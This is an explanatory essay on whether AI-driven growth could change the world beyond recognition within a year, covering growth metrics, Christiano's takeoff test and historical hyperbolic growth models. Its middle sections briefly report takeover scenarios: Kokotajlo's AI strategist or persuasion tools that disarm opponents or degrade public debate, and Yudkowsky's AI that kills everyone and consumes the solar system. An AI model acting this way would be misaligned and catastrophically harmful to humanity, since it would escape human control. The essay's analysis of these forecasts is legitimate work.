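# Can accelerating technological change make the world unrecognisable within a single year?

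## What "unrecognisable within a year" means and how it is measured

Within living memory, the world economy has grown by a few percent a year, and most people have found each year much like the one before. Some forecasters, most of whom work on artificial intelligence (AI), think this could end. If AI systems took over AI research, and then the research and labour behind everything else, change could speed up until a single year brought as much as decades do now. Writers call this an intelligence explosion, a takeoff or a singularity, but some use these terms to mean a change in what AI systems can do, others a change in the size of the economy, and others a change in the way people live.

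In *This Can't Go On*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, comes to the idea through economic history. He argues that growth at today's pace has to end somehow. At 2% a year the economy doubles about every 35 years, and after 8,200 years it would be some 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size, a figure larger than the number of atoms in the galaxy. He considers three endings: stagnation, collapse, and an explosion in which the world economy doubles "every year, or week, or hour". In the explosion, he writes, everything would change far faster than people could process it. The argument is fairly persuasive that present growth is temporary, but it gives no date, and a limit thousands of years away is weak evidence about this century. The case for an explosion soon has to come from the shape of the growth curve and from AI.

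Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, does give dates. In *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, AI systems first automate AI research and so produce superintelligence, meaning systems vastly smarter than people. These systems then solve robotics and make large advances across science within years, and an "industrial explosion" follows. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) collects what he wrote about growth. In one passage he expects 30% a year and beyond, "quite possibly multiple doublings a year", and in another only tens of percent. Because these forecasts differ so much, O'Neill and colleagues had to choose growth rates when they drew his scenario as a curve. They used 15% for 2027 and 30% from 2028 on, far below multiple doublings a year.

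In *Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable*, Steve Newman, who writes for the Golden Gate Institute for AI, foresees an "Unrecognizable Age" based on AI that can do nearly anything a person can, robots that come close to that standard in physical work, and large advances in materials and manufacturing. Past inventions suited only some uses, so workers could move to the jobs that remained. He argues that they would lose this option once AI could adapt to new work faster than people retrain. Newman discounts predictions of a revolution in the next few years, but he expects the necessary AI within 50 years, "conceivably much, much less". He describes how large the change will be but does not say that it would happen within a single year.

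There are also milder versions of the claim. OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, a news brief, reports that Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, has spoken of growth of 10 to 15% a year, and that Sholto Douglas, a researcher there, has advised people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s. The brief equates the second remark with growth of 100% a year, but it could also mean two doublings in a decade, which would require only about 15% a year.

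To compare these statements, it helps to keep three quantities apart:

- *AI capability* is what AI systems can do, whether or not anyone uses them for it.
- *World output*, or gross world product (GWP), is the inflation-adjusted value of everything the world produces in a year.
- *Daily life* covers how people work, travel, learn, stay healthy and spend their time.

The first two can already move at very different speeds. O'Neill and colleagues used data from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, on the length of task that an AI system completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a human professional. Between February 2019 and November 2025 that length doubled about every seven months, so it more than tripled each year and rose several thousandfold overall. O'Neill and colleagues add that it remains to be seen whether the trend holds for real-world tasks. World output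 meanwhile grew at its usual few percent a year. *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, a slide presentation, distinguishes "capabilities takeoff speed", which is how quickly AI improves as it approaches and passes human level, from "impact takeoff speed", which is how quickly its effect on the world increases.

Output can also grow rapidly without changing daily life, as in one of Newman's examples. In 2055, a company or government lands ten thousand robots on the asteroid Ceres, where they build enough equipment each year to double their number. Ten years later there are ten million, and with faster doubling there are ten trillion by 2075. Newman uses the example to show how an automated economy could get around permits, politics and fears about jobs. But even if this economy doubled every year for a decade, people on Earth might notice nothing until its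 discoveries reached them.

### Growth rates, doubling times and two kinds of curve

If output grows by a fraction *g* each year, it doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years. One year at that rate produces as much growth as ln(1 + *g*) / ln(1.03) ordinary years, meaning years of 3% growth, roughly the present pace.

| Annual growth of world output | Time to double | Ordinary years of growth in one such year |
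|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23.4 years | 1 |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 3.2 |
| 19% | 4.0 years | 5.9 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 8.9 |
| 100% | 1 year | 23.4 |
| 300% | 6 months | 46.9 |

The last column shows the gap between the milder and bolder forecasts more clearly. Amodei's 10% would put about three ordinary years of growth into one, and Aschenbrenner's "multiple doublings" would put in at least 47.

Each row of the table assumes a constant rate. Growth at a constant percentage rate is *exponential*, so every doubling takes the same amount of time and the curve is a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic axis. In *hyperbolic* growth, the percentage rate rises as the quantity gets bigger, so each doubling takes less time than the last. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, write the relation as d*Y*/d*t* ∝ *Y*^*c*, where *Y* is output. Growth is exponential when *c*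 equals 1 and hyperbolic when *c* is above 1.

Suppose, for illustration, that *c* is 2 and output now grows at 3% a year. The growth rate then doubles whenever output doubles. The first doubling takes about 17 years, the next about 8, and the following ones about 4, 2 and 1. After 33 years the formula gives infinite output. No economy can do that, and Karnofsky suggests reading such a result as the fastest growth possible before some physical limit takes hold. An exponential economy growing at 3% never doubles in a single year, whereas a hyperbolic economy with the same starting point does so within decades.

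Whether growth looks exponential or faster than exponential depends partly on where the chart begins. Karnofsky points out that world output since 1950 looks like a straight line on a logarithmic axis, but that the curve bends sharply upwards when the data are extended back to 5000 BC. Newman calls the long record "hyper-exponential", though one of his readers objected that on a logarithmic axis it looks like several exponential stretches joined together, with an ordinary exponential since 1950.

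Taken at face value, a one-year doubling would pack 23 ordinary years of growth into twelve months, about the distance from 2003 to 2026. People in 2003 had mobile phones, email and web search, but not smartphones as we know them or computers that could converse on any subject. Someone who skipped straight from 2003 to 2026 would have a good deal to learn and would find the AI systems astonishing, but would recognise the streets, the kitchens, the schools and most of the jobs. Karnofsky similarly sees little difference in daily life between 2018 and 2019 and a visible but moderate one between 2010 and 2019, and he describes 2019 as "hugely but not crazily different from 1980". At 3% a year, output roughly triples over the 39 years from 1980 to 2019, so a single doubling would fall short even of that difference.

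The forecasting essay *generational change* says that daily experience changes very little from year to year, even across the pandemic, while old photographs make the author's childhood look "almost unrecognizably remote and strange". If that childhood was about 45 years ago, ordinary growth since then amounts to about two doublings. On this rough conversion, "unrecognisable within a year" needs growth of around 300% in that year, which is what Aschenbrenner's boldest phrase implies and more than most of the formal measures require.

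Comparing a one-year doubling of world output with the changes since 2003 gives only a rough sense of scale, and most corrections make the doubling look bigger. World output grows partly because the population does. O'Neill and colleagues put growth in output *per person* at 2.07% a year over 1950–2024, which means a doubling every 34 years. Population hardly changes in twelve months, so a one-year doubling would give the average person 34 years' worth of gains, and the right comparison is with the early 1990s. Much of the growth since 2003 also came from poorer countries acquiring things that richer ones already had, whereas a doubling that came from new technology would presumably contain more that nobody had seen before. People also had 23 years to get used to the changes since 2003, and Karnofsky notes that somebody who wants a few extra years to adapt can usually take them today. However,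 if the extra output consisted mostly of robots and data centres used to build more of the same, homes and streets could look much as they did.

### What each measure would count

Economists and forecasters have tried to replace "unrecognisable" with checkable conditions. The simplest is a threshold for growth in gross world product (GWP). At Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra used "transformative AI" to mean AI that drives GWP to grow at about 20–30% a year, roughly ten times the present rate. In Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, Tom Davidson then asked whether economics gives strong reasons to rule out such growth. Erdil and Besiroglu made the threshold exact by defining *explosive growth* as GWP in some year exceeding 130% of its highest level in any earlier year.

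The definition compares output with its earlier maximum so that recovery from a collapse doesn't count as explosive growth. If a war cuts output from 100 to 70 and it recovers to 98 the year after, output has grown by 40% in one year, but the world is still poorer than it was before the war. Erdil and Besiroglu also specify that the figures must come from the relevant statistical agencies, working under conditions at least as good as in today's leading economies, which means that the agencies include new kinds of product and take their samples often enough.

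Published output figures would therefore show whether growth had reached the 30% threshold for explosive growth. But that threshold is too low for judging whether the world has become unrecognisable within a single year. One year at 30% adds about as much growth as nine ordinary years at 3%, so the world would change roughly as much as it did between 2017 and 2026, and hardly anyone would call the world of 2017 unrecognisable. The threshold is a sensible marker for a decade that transforms the world, because ten years at 30% would multiply output nearly fourteenfold, which would take almost ninety years at 3%.

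Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems do what their developers intend), proposed a different kind of test in his 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds". "Takeoff" means AI's rise from having little influence in the world to having overwhelming influence. AI Impacts, a research group, compares his proposal with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's older definitions, in which a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Those definitions are vague about when takeoff starts and ends. Christiano instead calls takeoff slow if the world economy completes a doubling within four years before the first one-year doubling begins. He added that an eight-year doubling should likewise come before a two-year one.

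A four-year doubling needs average growth of 19% a year, while world growth in living memory has ranged from slightly below zero to about 7%, according to Karnofsky. So even a takeoff that Christiano calls slow would be the fastest economic change on record. It would count as moderate on Bostrom's scale.

Two invented paths show how the test works. In the first, output grows by 15%, 20%, 25% and 30% in successive years and then doubles in the fifth. It rises 2.2 times over the first four years, so the four-year doubling comes first and takeoff is slow. In the second, output grows by 3%, 5%, 10% and 30% and then doubles. It rises only 1.5 times over the first four years, so takeoff is fast, even though growth in the fourth year already met the threshold for explosive growth. On a smooth hyperbolic curve, takeoff is slow as long as each doubling takes at least a quarter as long as the one before.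 In the illustration above, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and the four-year doubling ends two years before the one-year doubling starts. The test therefore measures how abrupt the change is, since both invented paths include a one-year doubling and differ only in how much warning the world gets.

*Will there be a complete 4 year interval in which world output doubles* (2018) opened the test to public forecasts on the platform Metaculus on 29 March 2018, about a month after Christiano's essay. The question resolves "yes" if world output completes a four-year doubling before the first one-year doubling, and "no" if a one-year doubling comes first. It closes to new forecasts on 1 January 2030 and is scheduled to resolve on 1 January 2050.

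The headline wording has no natural answer if output keeps growing at 3% until 2050 and neither doubling ever happens. The forecasters' probability of "yes", 57% in one snapshot of the question, is not the chance of rapid growth, because forecasters can agree on that number while disagreeing completely about whether growth will speed up. Annual figures could also obscure a twelve-month doubling that begins in July, because it would be spread over the totals for two calendar years. Settling the question cleanly would take quarterly or monthly estimates of world output.

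The third approach counts *years of progress*. It takes the advance a field made over, say, the last ten years at its usual pace, and measures how long the next advance of the same size takes. If it takes one year, the field has fitted ten years of progress into one. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* is the main paper to use this measure. Its recommendations include early work on the rights of digital beings and on legal rules for property claims in space. The measure appeals to people who think about institutions because problems like these arrive with the technology, while legislatures keep working at their usual pace.

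It is hard to define a year of progress as a unit. For AI itself, a reasonable candidate is *effective compute*, the computing power used to train a system multiplied by the quality of its algorithms. If effective compute rose in one year by the same factor as in the previous five, it would be fair to call that five years of progress, at least in that input. No comparable measure exists for technology as a whole. Karnofsky uses a rough substitute, Isaac Asimov's chronology of science and discovery, in which 553 of 654 pages deal with the years after 1500 although the book begins four million years ago. He concedes that such works may favour the recent past. Page counts can support the claim that discovery has sped up over millennia, but they cannot be used to distinguish a year containing five years of progress from one containing fifteen. Settling a claim about technology in general would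 require a panel of experts to agree on what a normal decade had produced and then on whether the new year had matched it.

Writers using the phrase can also easily shift from one quantity to another. *the next decades will plausibly be completely insane*, a forum post that summarises research on the subject, starts from the number of AI models that people can run, which it says grows 25-fold a year. It then moves to research ability, then to innovation, and finally to "potentially hundreds of years of growth in a few years". Each step may be right, but each needs its own argument. A century of progress in AI algorithms could leave most of medicine unchanged, and even a century's worth of medical discoveries could go unused while clinical trials ran at their usual speed.

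### The dispute over output as a measure

Most of the argument about measurement concerns world output, because it is the one quantity with an official figure. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo has made the longest case against using it. He is concerned with the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. He argues that advances in AI would cause both output growth and a point of no return, but that different advances might cause each, and after different delays. Anyone who uses output as a guide therefore has to show that the AI capabilities behind each are closely linked and that the delays are similar, and he sees no good reason to expect either.

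Kokotajlo supports this by listing ways the decisive event could come first. To speed up the whole economy, AI probably has to be cheaper than the workers it replaces, and firms have to design products, build factories and displace competitors. A single system that costs a million dollars a day to run could be useless for that but still worth having as a political faction's strategist. Governments in a cold war might keep their best systems off the market. AI persuasion tools might damage public debate so badly that a society could no longer deal with the problem. He also describes the reverse case, in which an AI costing $10,000 per hour of thought disarms its opponents early on, and the economy, held back by that cost, still doubles over four years before it doubles in one. Growth would then meet Christiano's test for a slow takeoff, but only after the decisive event had happened.

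Kokotajlo's historical example is European conquest. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, while growth in world output had barely begun to pick up. Christiano answered that the growth was already visible in those countries. England's population, for example, had been growing unusually fast for centuries. Kokotajlo accepted that the output of the most advanced countries is a better measure than world output, and that the example supported him less than he had thought.

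He proposes judging a takeoff not by output but by several conditions in the period before the point of no return: whether smaller failures give warning, how varied the AI systems are, how widely people recognise the risk, how many projects are near the front, and how strange and fast-moving events have become. He admits that nobody could resolve a bet on this list as it stands, but he would rather start from what matters and make it precise later than start from a precise number that measures something else. This seems a fair choice for his purpose, which is assessing risk. It helps less in judging whether the world changes within a year, since only the last condition is about the amount of change.

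Another objection concerns how statisticians add up different kinds of goods. The simplest way to compare output across years is to price a fixed basket. Suppose that AI makes half of a $100 basket ten times cheaper to produce and doesn't change the cost of the other half. The basket now costs $55, so the same effort yields about 1.8 times as much. If the first half becomes ten thousand times cheaper instead, the basket costs just over $50 and the same effort yields about 2.0 times as much. Measured output is only about 10% higher in the second case, even though half the basket is a thousand times cheaper to produce than in the first.

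Statistical agencies do better than this in practice because they revise their baskets to include new products, as Erdil and Besiroglu's definition requires. Revision does not remove the effect, because people usually spend a smaller share of their income on a good as it becomes very cheap, and further price falls then add less to measured growth. Economists can defend this result, since a thousandth free film adds less to a person's life than the first. But output then reflects what people will pay for one more unit of a good, while "unrecognisable" refers to how different the world has become. Measured growth therefore errs mostly by understating change. A measured doubling of world output in a year would be strong evidence of a very large economic change, but measured growth of 5% would be only weak evidence that no such change had happened.

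Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects growth to stay near its usual rate until an AI system kills everyone within seconds. He argues this in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a transcript in which he answers "Takeoff speeds" passage by passage. His first main reason is that regulation and slow adoption keep output growing at its usual rate. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day achieves little when approval takes months, and AI that could build houses does not help where the houses are illegal. Weaker AI systems would therefore never change growth much, while one strong enough to ignore these barriers would change it all at once. His second main reason is that small differences in design can have enormous effects. The reaction in a nuclear pile dies away at a neutron multiplication factor of 0.999 and runs out of control at 1.001. Similarly,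 chimpanzees have most of the machinery of a human brain but far less than a tenth of the human effect on the planet.

If he is right, every measure based on output fails in the most extreme case. O'Neill and colleagues drew his scenario as a few years of gradually rising growth followed by an abrupt fall to zero in 2031, so the greatest change in history would appear in the statistics as a depression. Yudkowsky is willing to count an AI consuming the solar system in a few days as a one-year doubling of world output, and on that reading he is confident that no four-year doubling will come first. The choice of reading matters to anyone who bets on the test, because two people could watch the same events and disagree about whether world output had doubled or fallen to zero.

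Christiano defends output as a measure because growth is observable and should move with the other consequences of very powerful AI, such as large military advantages. His defence relies on AI progress being continuous. Before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, he argues, somebody will build one that is merely very powerful, good enough for growth of perhaps 50% a year but not 100%, and the gap between the two will probably be years. He reasons that if it pays investors to raise some sum to train a system that could take over the world, it almost certainly paid six months earlier to raise half as much for a system that could merely transform it, and collect the profits in between. He rejects the comparison with chimpanzees because evolution was not trying to make them economically useful, whereas AI developers are trying to make useful systems. He also expects adoption delays to shrink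 as AI improves, so systems of middling power would take a middling time to spread.

Yudkowsky replies that this assumes a smooth path from better technology to greater impact, which is the point in dispute, and that "before" may mean five days rather than five years. The investment argument seems to show that somebody will profit from weaker systems, but it is less clear that the profits would be large enough, or last long enough, to double the world economy.

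Christiano later reduced that part of the disagreement to a simple model in which AI can replace people perfectly, total output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. The first one-year doubling then begins when AI output equals human output, because the total goes from 1 + 1 to 1 + 3. Four years earlier, AI output was about an eightieth of human output, so the total has almost doubled since then. Ordinary growth in human output makes up the difference, so takeoff is slow, but barely. If AI output instead grows tenfold each year, the first one-year doubling begins when AI output is only an eighth of human output. The total has grown by little more than a quarter in the previous four years, so takeoff is fast.

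In this model, whether takeoff is slow or fast depends on how much AI's contribution to output grows each year, with the dividing line a little above threefold. Christiano expects the real takeoff to be slower than the model predicts, mainly because people and AI systems produce more together than they would separately, which raises output earlier. One of his critics thinks this effect is small enough to ignore. Christiano has since become less confident that takeoff will be slow by his own test. He also grants that the same few years might count as a slow or a fast takeoff depending on the accounting, particularly on how much value one assigns to research done by AI systems compared with other intellectual work.

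## What long-run growth curves predict

World output now grows by about 3% a year, so its growth rate would have to rise about thirtyfold for output to double in one year. The oldest numerical argument that this might happen is based on long-run history, in which population and output have tended to grow faster as they became larger. The usual explanation is a feedback loop in which more people have more ideas, and better ideas allow the world to support more people.

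### How the loop produces a hyperbola

Let *N* be the number of people and *A* the level of technology, measured by the number of people it can support. Suppose that every person has the same chance of finding a useful idea in a given year, and that each idea raises *A* by the same small percentage. The percentage growth rate of *A* is then proportional to *N*. This works because any number of people can use an idea at once, whereas a plough can serve only one or two. Suppose also that people live near subsistence, so that whenever technology improves, population rises until it has absorbed the gain. *N* then grows at the same rate as *A*, and

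d*N*/d*t* = *N*²/*C*,

where *C* is a constant. The equation is easiest to solve for 1/*N*, which changes at the constant rate −1/*C*. It falls along a straight line and reaches zero at some date *t*₀, so

*N* = *C*/(*t*₀ − *t*).

This is hyperbolic growth with an exponent *c* of 2, the case illustrated earlier. Population is inversely proportional to the time left before *t*₀, so each doubling takes half the time left when it begins. A doubling that begins eight years before *t*₀ takes four years, one that begins four years before takes two, and one that begins two years before takes one.

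In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025), the physicist Victor Yakovenko derives a slightly more general version, in which knowledge and population each grow in proportion to the other. The growth rate of population then equals a constant plus *N*/*C*, so growth looks exponential while the population is small and becomes hyperbolic once it is large.

### Friday 13 November 2026

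Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, were the first to fit such a curve to world population and present its end date as a literal prediction, though they may not have meant it seriously. Biologists usually assume that crowding slows growth, as it does for fruit flies. The three researchers, who worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois, argued that people are different because they can communicate and form coalitions. At the extreme, they argued, the whole population acts like a single player in a game against nature, and a larger population may play it better.

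They assumed that the growth rate rises with *N* to the power 1/*k* and left the data to determine *k*, where a value of 1 gives the simple hyperbola. A literature search gave them 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, and they removed any that seemed to copy another. A least-squares fit gave

*N* = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99.

The exponent is almost exactly 1, and the population estimates typically lie within about 7% of the curve. The margin of error on the doomsday date is 5.5 years. By the paper's calculation, Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30, if they had known the formula and the population figures of their time.

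The decimal 2026.87 falls in the middle of November, and the paper's title names Friday the 13th. Yakovenko explains the choice of day as a joke, because 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. According to Time magazine, von Foerster did not believe that the population would become infinite and used the equation to draw attention to population control. The paper proposes a "peoplo-stat" that would hold the average family to just above two children. Without it, according to the paper, our great-great-grandchildren would "be squeezed to death" rather than starve.

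For November 2024, two years before the end, the formula gives 1.79 × 10¹¹ / 2^0.99, or about 90 billion people. The actual population was a little over 8 billion (8.062 billion in 2023, according to Yakovenko's data). For early October 2026, five weeks before the end, the formula gives about 1.7 trillion.

The prediction held up for longer than this comparison suggests. The formula gives a population of 4.7 billion for 1987, and the actual population was already higher. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists the follow-ups in *Science*, including James Serrin's "Is Doomsday on Target?" (1975) and Umpleby's own "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" (1987).

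By then, the growth rate had been falling for almost twenty years. Roodman (2020) notes in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* that it peaked at 2.1% in 1968 and has since halved. The formula requires a rate of 1.7% in 1968 and 3.7% in 2000. Because population had been growing faster than the formula required, the later shortfall in growth took decades to show in the number of people. Writers therefore date the departure from the curve differently. Yakovenko, who looks at the number of people, puts it after 2000. On his chart of 1/*N*, the data fall along an almost straight line towards zero and then bend away from that line.

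Alexander (2019), in *1960*, a post on the blog Slate Star Codex, plots the time the world economy took to double. Until around 1960, this doubling time fell along a nearly straight line that would have reached zero in the early 21st century. He attributes the break to slower population growth. He argues that the feedback loop behind accelerating growth needs extra output to lead to extra people, and that it stopped working when people grew richer and began to have fewer children. In his account, machinery made up for some of the missing workers but could not replace the missing researchers.

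Yakovenko's explanation is more physical. On a hyperbola, the characteristic time of growth (the inverse of the growth rate) equals the time left before *t*₀. He argues that growth cannot accelerate further once that time shrinks to about a human lifespan (64 years in his fit). He predicts that population will peak at 8.23 billion in 2030 and fall to 5.82 billion by 2062, whereas the United Nations expects the peak in the mid-2080s. His forecast is much weaker than his account of the past. The steep fall comes from his choice of a symmetrical curve, borrowed from quantum physics, rather than from data on births and deaths. The predicted peak is also only 2% above the 2023 figure, and a population growing at just under 1% a year would pass it in less than three years.

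### Kremer's and Roodman's models

Von Foerster and his colleagues had no economic model behind their curve. The economist Michael Kremer supplied one in 1993, building on work by the demographer Ronald Lee. In the model, as described in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020), population and technology together produce output, income per person stays at subsistence, and technology improves faster when there are more people. Kremer compared the population's growth rate over each interval with its size at the start of that interval, using estimates from a million years ago to 1960, just before the decline in births. The growth rate rose with population to the power 1.03 in one version and 1.22 in another. The loop derived above requires a power of 1. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* reports a similar pattern for output, with growth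 rates rising roughly in line with the size of the world economy.

David Roodman, working for Open Philanthropy, built a model that allows for accidents such as the Black Death. He used output rather than population because he considered it a better guide to the capacity to innovate. In his equation, the growth rate of world output is *sY^B* plus a small term for depreciation and a random shock at every moment, where *Y* is output and *s* is a constant. Any *B* above zero makes growth faster than exponential, and a *B* of 1 gives the same curve as the simple loop. Shocks have lasting effects because an early invention speeds up all later growth. In twenty simulated histories starting in 10,000 BCE, growth took off by 3000 BCE in one and had not taken off by 5000 CE in others.

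When Roodman fitted his model to output from 10,000 BCE to 2019, it made infinite output all but certain, though he had hoped that including randomness would make it merely possible. The estimated median date was 2047, with a 95% confidence range of 16 years either way. On a smooth curve with his estimate of *B*, 0.55, each doubling takes about 32% of the time left before infinity, so a four-year doubling would run from 2034 to 2038 and the first one-year doubling would begin late in 2043.

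The date depends heavily on the data that go into the fit:

| Data used in Roodman's model | Median date of infinity |
|---|---|
| Output from 10,000 BCE to 2019 (his preferred version) | 2047 |
| Output from 1 million BCE, one figure per decade after 1950 | 2041 |
| Output from 1 million BCE, yearly figures after 1950 | 2060 |
| Output from 10,000 BCE, stopping in 2000 | 2031 |
| The same period, with Brad De Long's output estimates | 2022 |
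| Population from 10,000 BCE | 2175 |

Two of these rows are particularly damaging to the forecast. Extending the data from 2000 to 2019 moves the predicted date from 2031 to 2047, so the date receded almost as fast as time passed. With De Long's estimates, the predicted date has already passed. When Roodman applied the model to income per person, most simulated histories reached infinity before 6600 BCE.

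He also tested the model by fitting it only to the figures before a given date and simulating what came next. Actual output in 1820 lay at the 95th percentile of the simulations, and the figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th. The four figures since 1990 were all low in the simulated range. Growth was therefore faster in the nineteenth century than the earlier record implied, and it has recently been slower. A smooth curve ending in 2047 needs growth of about 6.5% in 2019 and almost 9% in 2026, but world output grew by 3.7% a year between 2000 and 2019, doubling over that period. The 16-year range measures only how precisely the data fix the median date if the equation is right, and this test suggests that the equation leaves out something important.

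### Hanson's sequence of growth modes

Hanson (1998), in *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes*, describes two million years of world output as a combination of three exponential growth modes, which he calls hunting, farming and industry. Each mode increased world output by a factor of a few hundred, and each grew about a hundred times faster than the one before. Hanson writes that this pattern "weakly suggests" that a new mode could appear within a century and double output in a matter of days.

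*Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998), an online message from June of that year, gives 15 years as the economy's doubling time in the present growth mode. If the doubling time fell to a hundredth of that, about 55 days, output would grow about a hundredfold in a year. But the message gives a range of one month to four years for the next mode's doubling time, which implies annual growth of anywhere from about four-thousandfold down to 19%. Two past transitions, from hunting to farming and from farming to industry, are too few to narrow this range.

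The predicted timing is equally imprecise. Growth by a factor of 300 takes about eight doublings, or about 120 years at 15 years per doubling. Hanson wrote in his message that the present mode had lasted about a century by 1998. If it has to grow as much as the earlier modes did, the next mode should begin at about the present time, though Hanson allowed until roughly 2048.

Hanson and the hyperbolic modellers disagree most about what the steady growth since 1950 means. If growth is hyperbolic, the growth rate should have kept rising, so each ordinary year counts against the theory. If growth comes in a sequence of modes, as Hanson argues, the rate stays steady until the next mode becomes large enough to matter, and seventy ordinary years are little help in predicting when that will be. Hanson's view is therefore harder to refute with recent data, but it is also less useful as a forecast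 because it doesn't explain what would start the next mode.

The two readings also imply different amounts of warning. Suppose a new sector doubles every 55 days while the old economy doubles every 15 years. The first one-year doubling of total output would begin when the new sector is only about 1% of the total. Output would have grown by about a fifth over the previous four years, so no four-year doubling would come first. The transition could be more gradual if the old and new sectors need each other's products. Hanson found that industry complemented farming in this way, which made the industrial revolution smoother than a sum of two exponentials would have been.

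*The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010), a blog essay, takes the step view to its conclusion by placing the singularity in the long nineteenth century and its end no later than 1918. The industrial revolution transformed human life, ecology and social organisation, but it took generations and ended in growth of a few percent a year.

### Kurzweil's law and the curves that level off

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, argues that technology as a whole accelerates. In his "law of accelerating returns", each generation of tools helps people build the next, so the rate of progress grows exponentially. In 2001 he calculated that the 21st century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. The calculation assumes that the rate doubles every decade. Ten years at twice the 2000 rate, ten at four times, and so on up to 1,024 times, add up to 20,460 years.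 The rate never becomes infinite, but by the middle of the 2050s each year would bring almost fifty years of progress at the 2000 rate.

On that schedule, progress in 2026 should be about six times as fast as in 2000. Growth in world output shows no such change, and there is no agreed unit for measuring progress in technology as a whole. Some of Kurzweil's specific forecasts are easier to check. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) recounts that in 2009 he expected technology to be able to restore him to a biological age of forty by 2024, which does not appear to have happened. He now says that from 2029 diligent people will gain back at least a year of life expectancy for every year that passes. The missed forecast illustrates the danger of assuming that other fields will keep pace with computing, though one miss in medicine cannot refute a law about technology in general.

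Andrey Korotayev accepts that simple mathematical functions describe the acceleration of evolution and history remarkably well over billions of years, but he rejects Kurzweil's conclusion. He thinks the date at which the curve becomes infinite more likely marks an inflection point, after which change slows. The physicist Sergei Kapitza had proposed a curve of this kind for population in 1996, in which the number of people added each year peaks and the total then approaches a ceiling. Yakovenko objects that Kapitza put the peak too early, first at 2007 and later at 2000, while the straight line in 1/*N* points to 2030.

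A curve that levels off can look almost the same as one that runs to infinity until close to the date when the second becomes infinite. With Yakovenko's values, his hyperbola and his curve with a peak differ by 3% in 1900 and by 10% in 1960. The estimates that von Foerster and his colleagues used were scattered by 7%. So in 1960 nobody could have told from the fit alone whether population was heading for infinity or a peak.

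Some economists doubt that technology has grown even exponentially in modern times. *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2023) finds that total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given quantities of labour and capital, rises by roughly constant amounts rather than constant percentages. For example, if productivity gains 2% of its present level every year, it will double in fifty years, and the same yearly gain will then amount to growth of only 1%. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) reaches the same result and adds that professional forecasts also fit the additive pattern. Philippon (2023) also finds accelerations, with the yearly increments becoming larger around 1650, 1830 and 1930. His results resemble Hanson's steps more than a hyperbola, with growth slowing in percentage terms between the steps.

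### How far the ancient figures can be trusted

Roodman calculates his output figure for 10,000 BCE, $1.6 billion, by multiplying 4 million people by a subsistence income of $400 a year. Most people lived close to subsistence until about 1800, so before then the output series is largely the population series in different units and cannot serve as independent confirmation. The early population figures are also uncertain. Roodman quotes Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose estimates are widely used, on their early figures: "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often."

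Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* argues at greatest length against fitting a hyperbola to such numbers. Garfinkel argues that the numbers are too unreliable to show growth rising in proportion to size before the industrial revolution, and that a few separate jumps may fit the record equally well. Errors in the data distort growth rates more than totals. Growth of 0.03% a year raises a population by 35% in a thousand years, so if the first estimate is a fifth too low and the last a fifth too high, there may have been no growth.

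Roodman replied in the comments on Garfinkel's post that the important question is whether *B* is above zero, not whether it equals 1 as in Kremer's model. Any positive value makes growth faster than exponential and output infinite by a finite date. He had also tested how data errors would affect his forecast. Lowering all the output figures, the oldest by the largest factor, moved the median date to 2050, and raising them in the same way moved it to 2043. This answers the worry that estimates of ancient output are systematically too high or too low, but it doesn't address errors that vary from one date to the next, which could make a few jumps look like a smooth rise, or the reverse. Karnofsky, in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, calls the data a reasonable but ambiguous fit with accelerating growth and says he is far from confident.

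None of this puts the acceleration itself in doubt. In a report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson notes that in Roodman's series, growth in world output first exceeded 0.03% a year in 5000 BCE, 0.3% in 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. No plausible error in the data could explain all of a hundredfold rise. The ancient data are too poor to show whether growth rose smoothly or in steps, and a forecast that extends the curve depends on which it was. Davidson observes that naively extrapolating the three dates gives 30% growth within a few decades, but a hyperbola through only the last two would have reached 30% around the mid-twentieth century.

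### What an infinite result can mean

Infinite output is impossible, so each of these formulas must fail before its end date. Roodman notes that his own equation omits the time innovations take to spread, changes in how much people save and invest, and the energy and natural resources that production uses. Adding a resource that economic activity depletes can turn growth into collapse. In one simulation, output took off, the resource ran down, and output fell almost to zero. Roodman takes the infinity as a sign that the system is unstable and could either surge or collapse. He quotes Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who say that a singularity in a formula foreshadows a "change of regime".

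It is sensible to read the infinity as a sign of a regime change, but this leaves little of the forecast, because the change can be a surge, a collapse or a quiet fall in births like the one that ended hyperbolic population growth. The infinity also depends on a detail of the mathematics. In Lee's model, which came before Kremer's, population and technology can grow at an ever-increasing rate without becoming infinite on any date.

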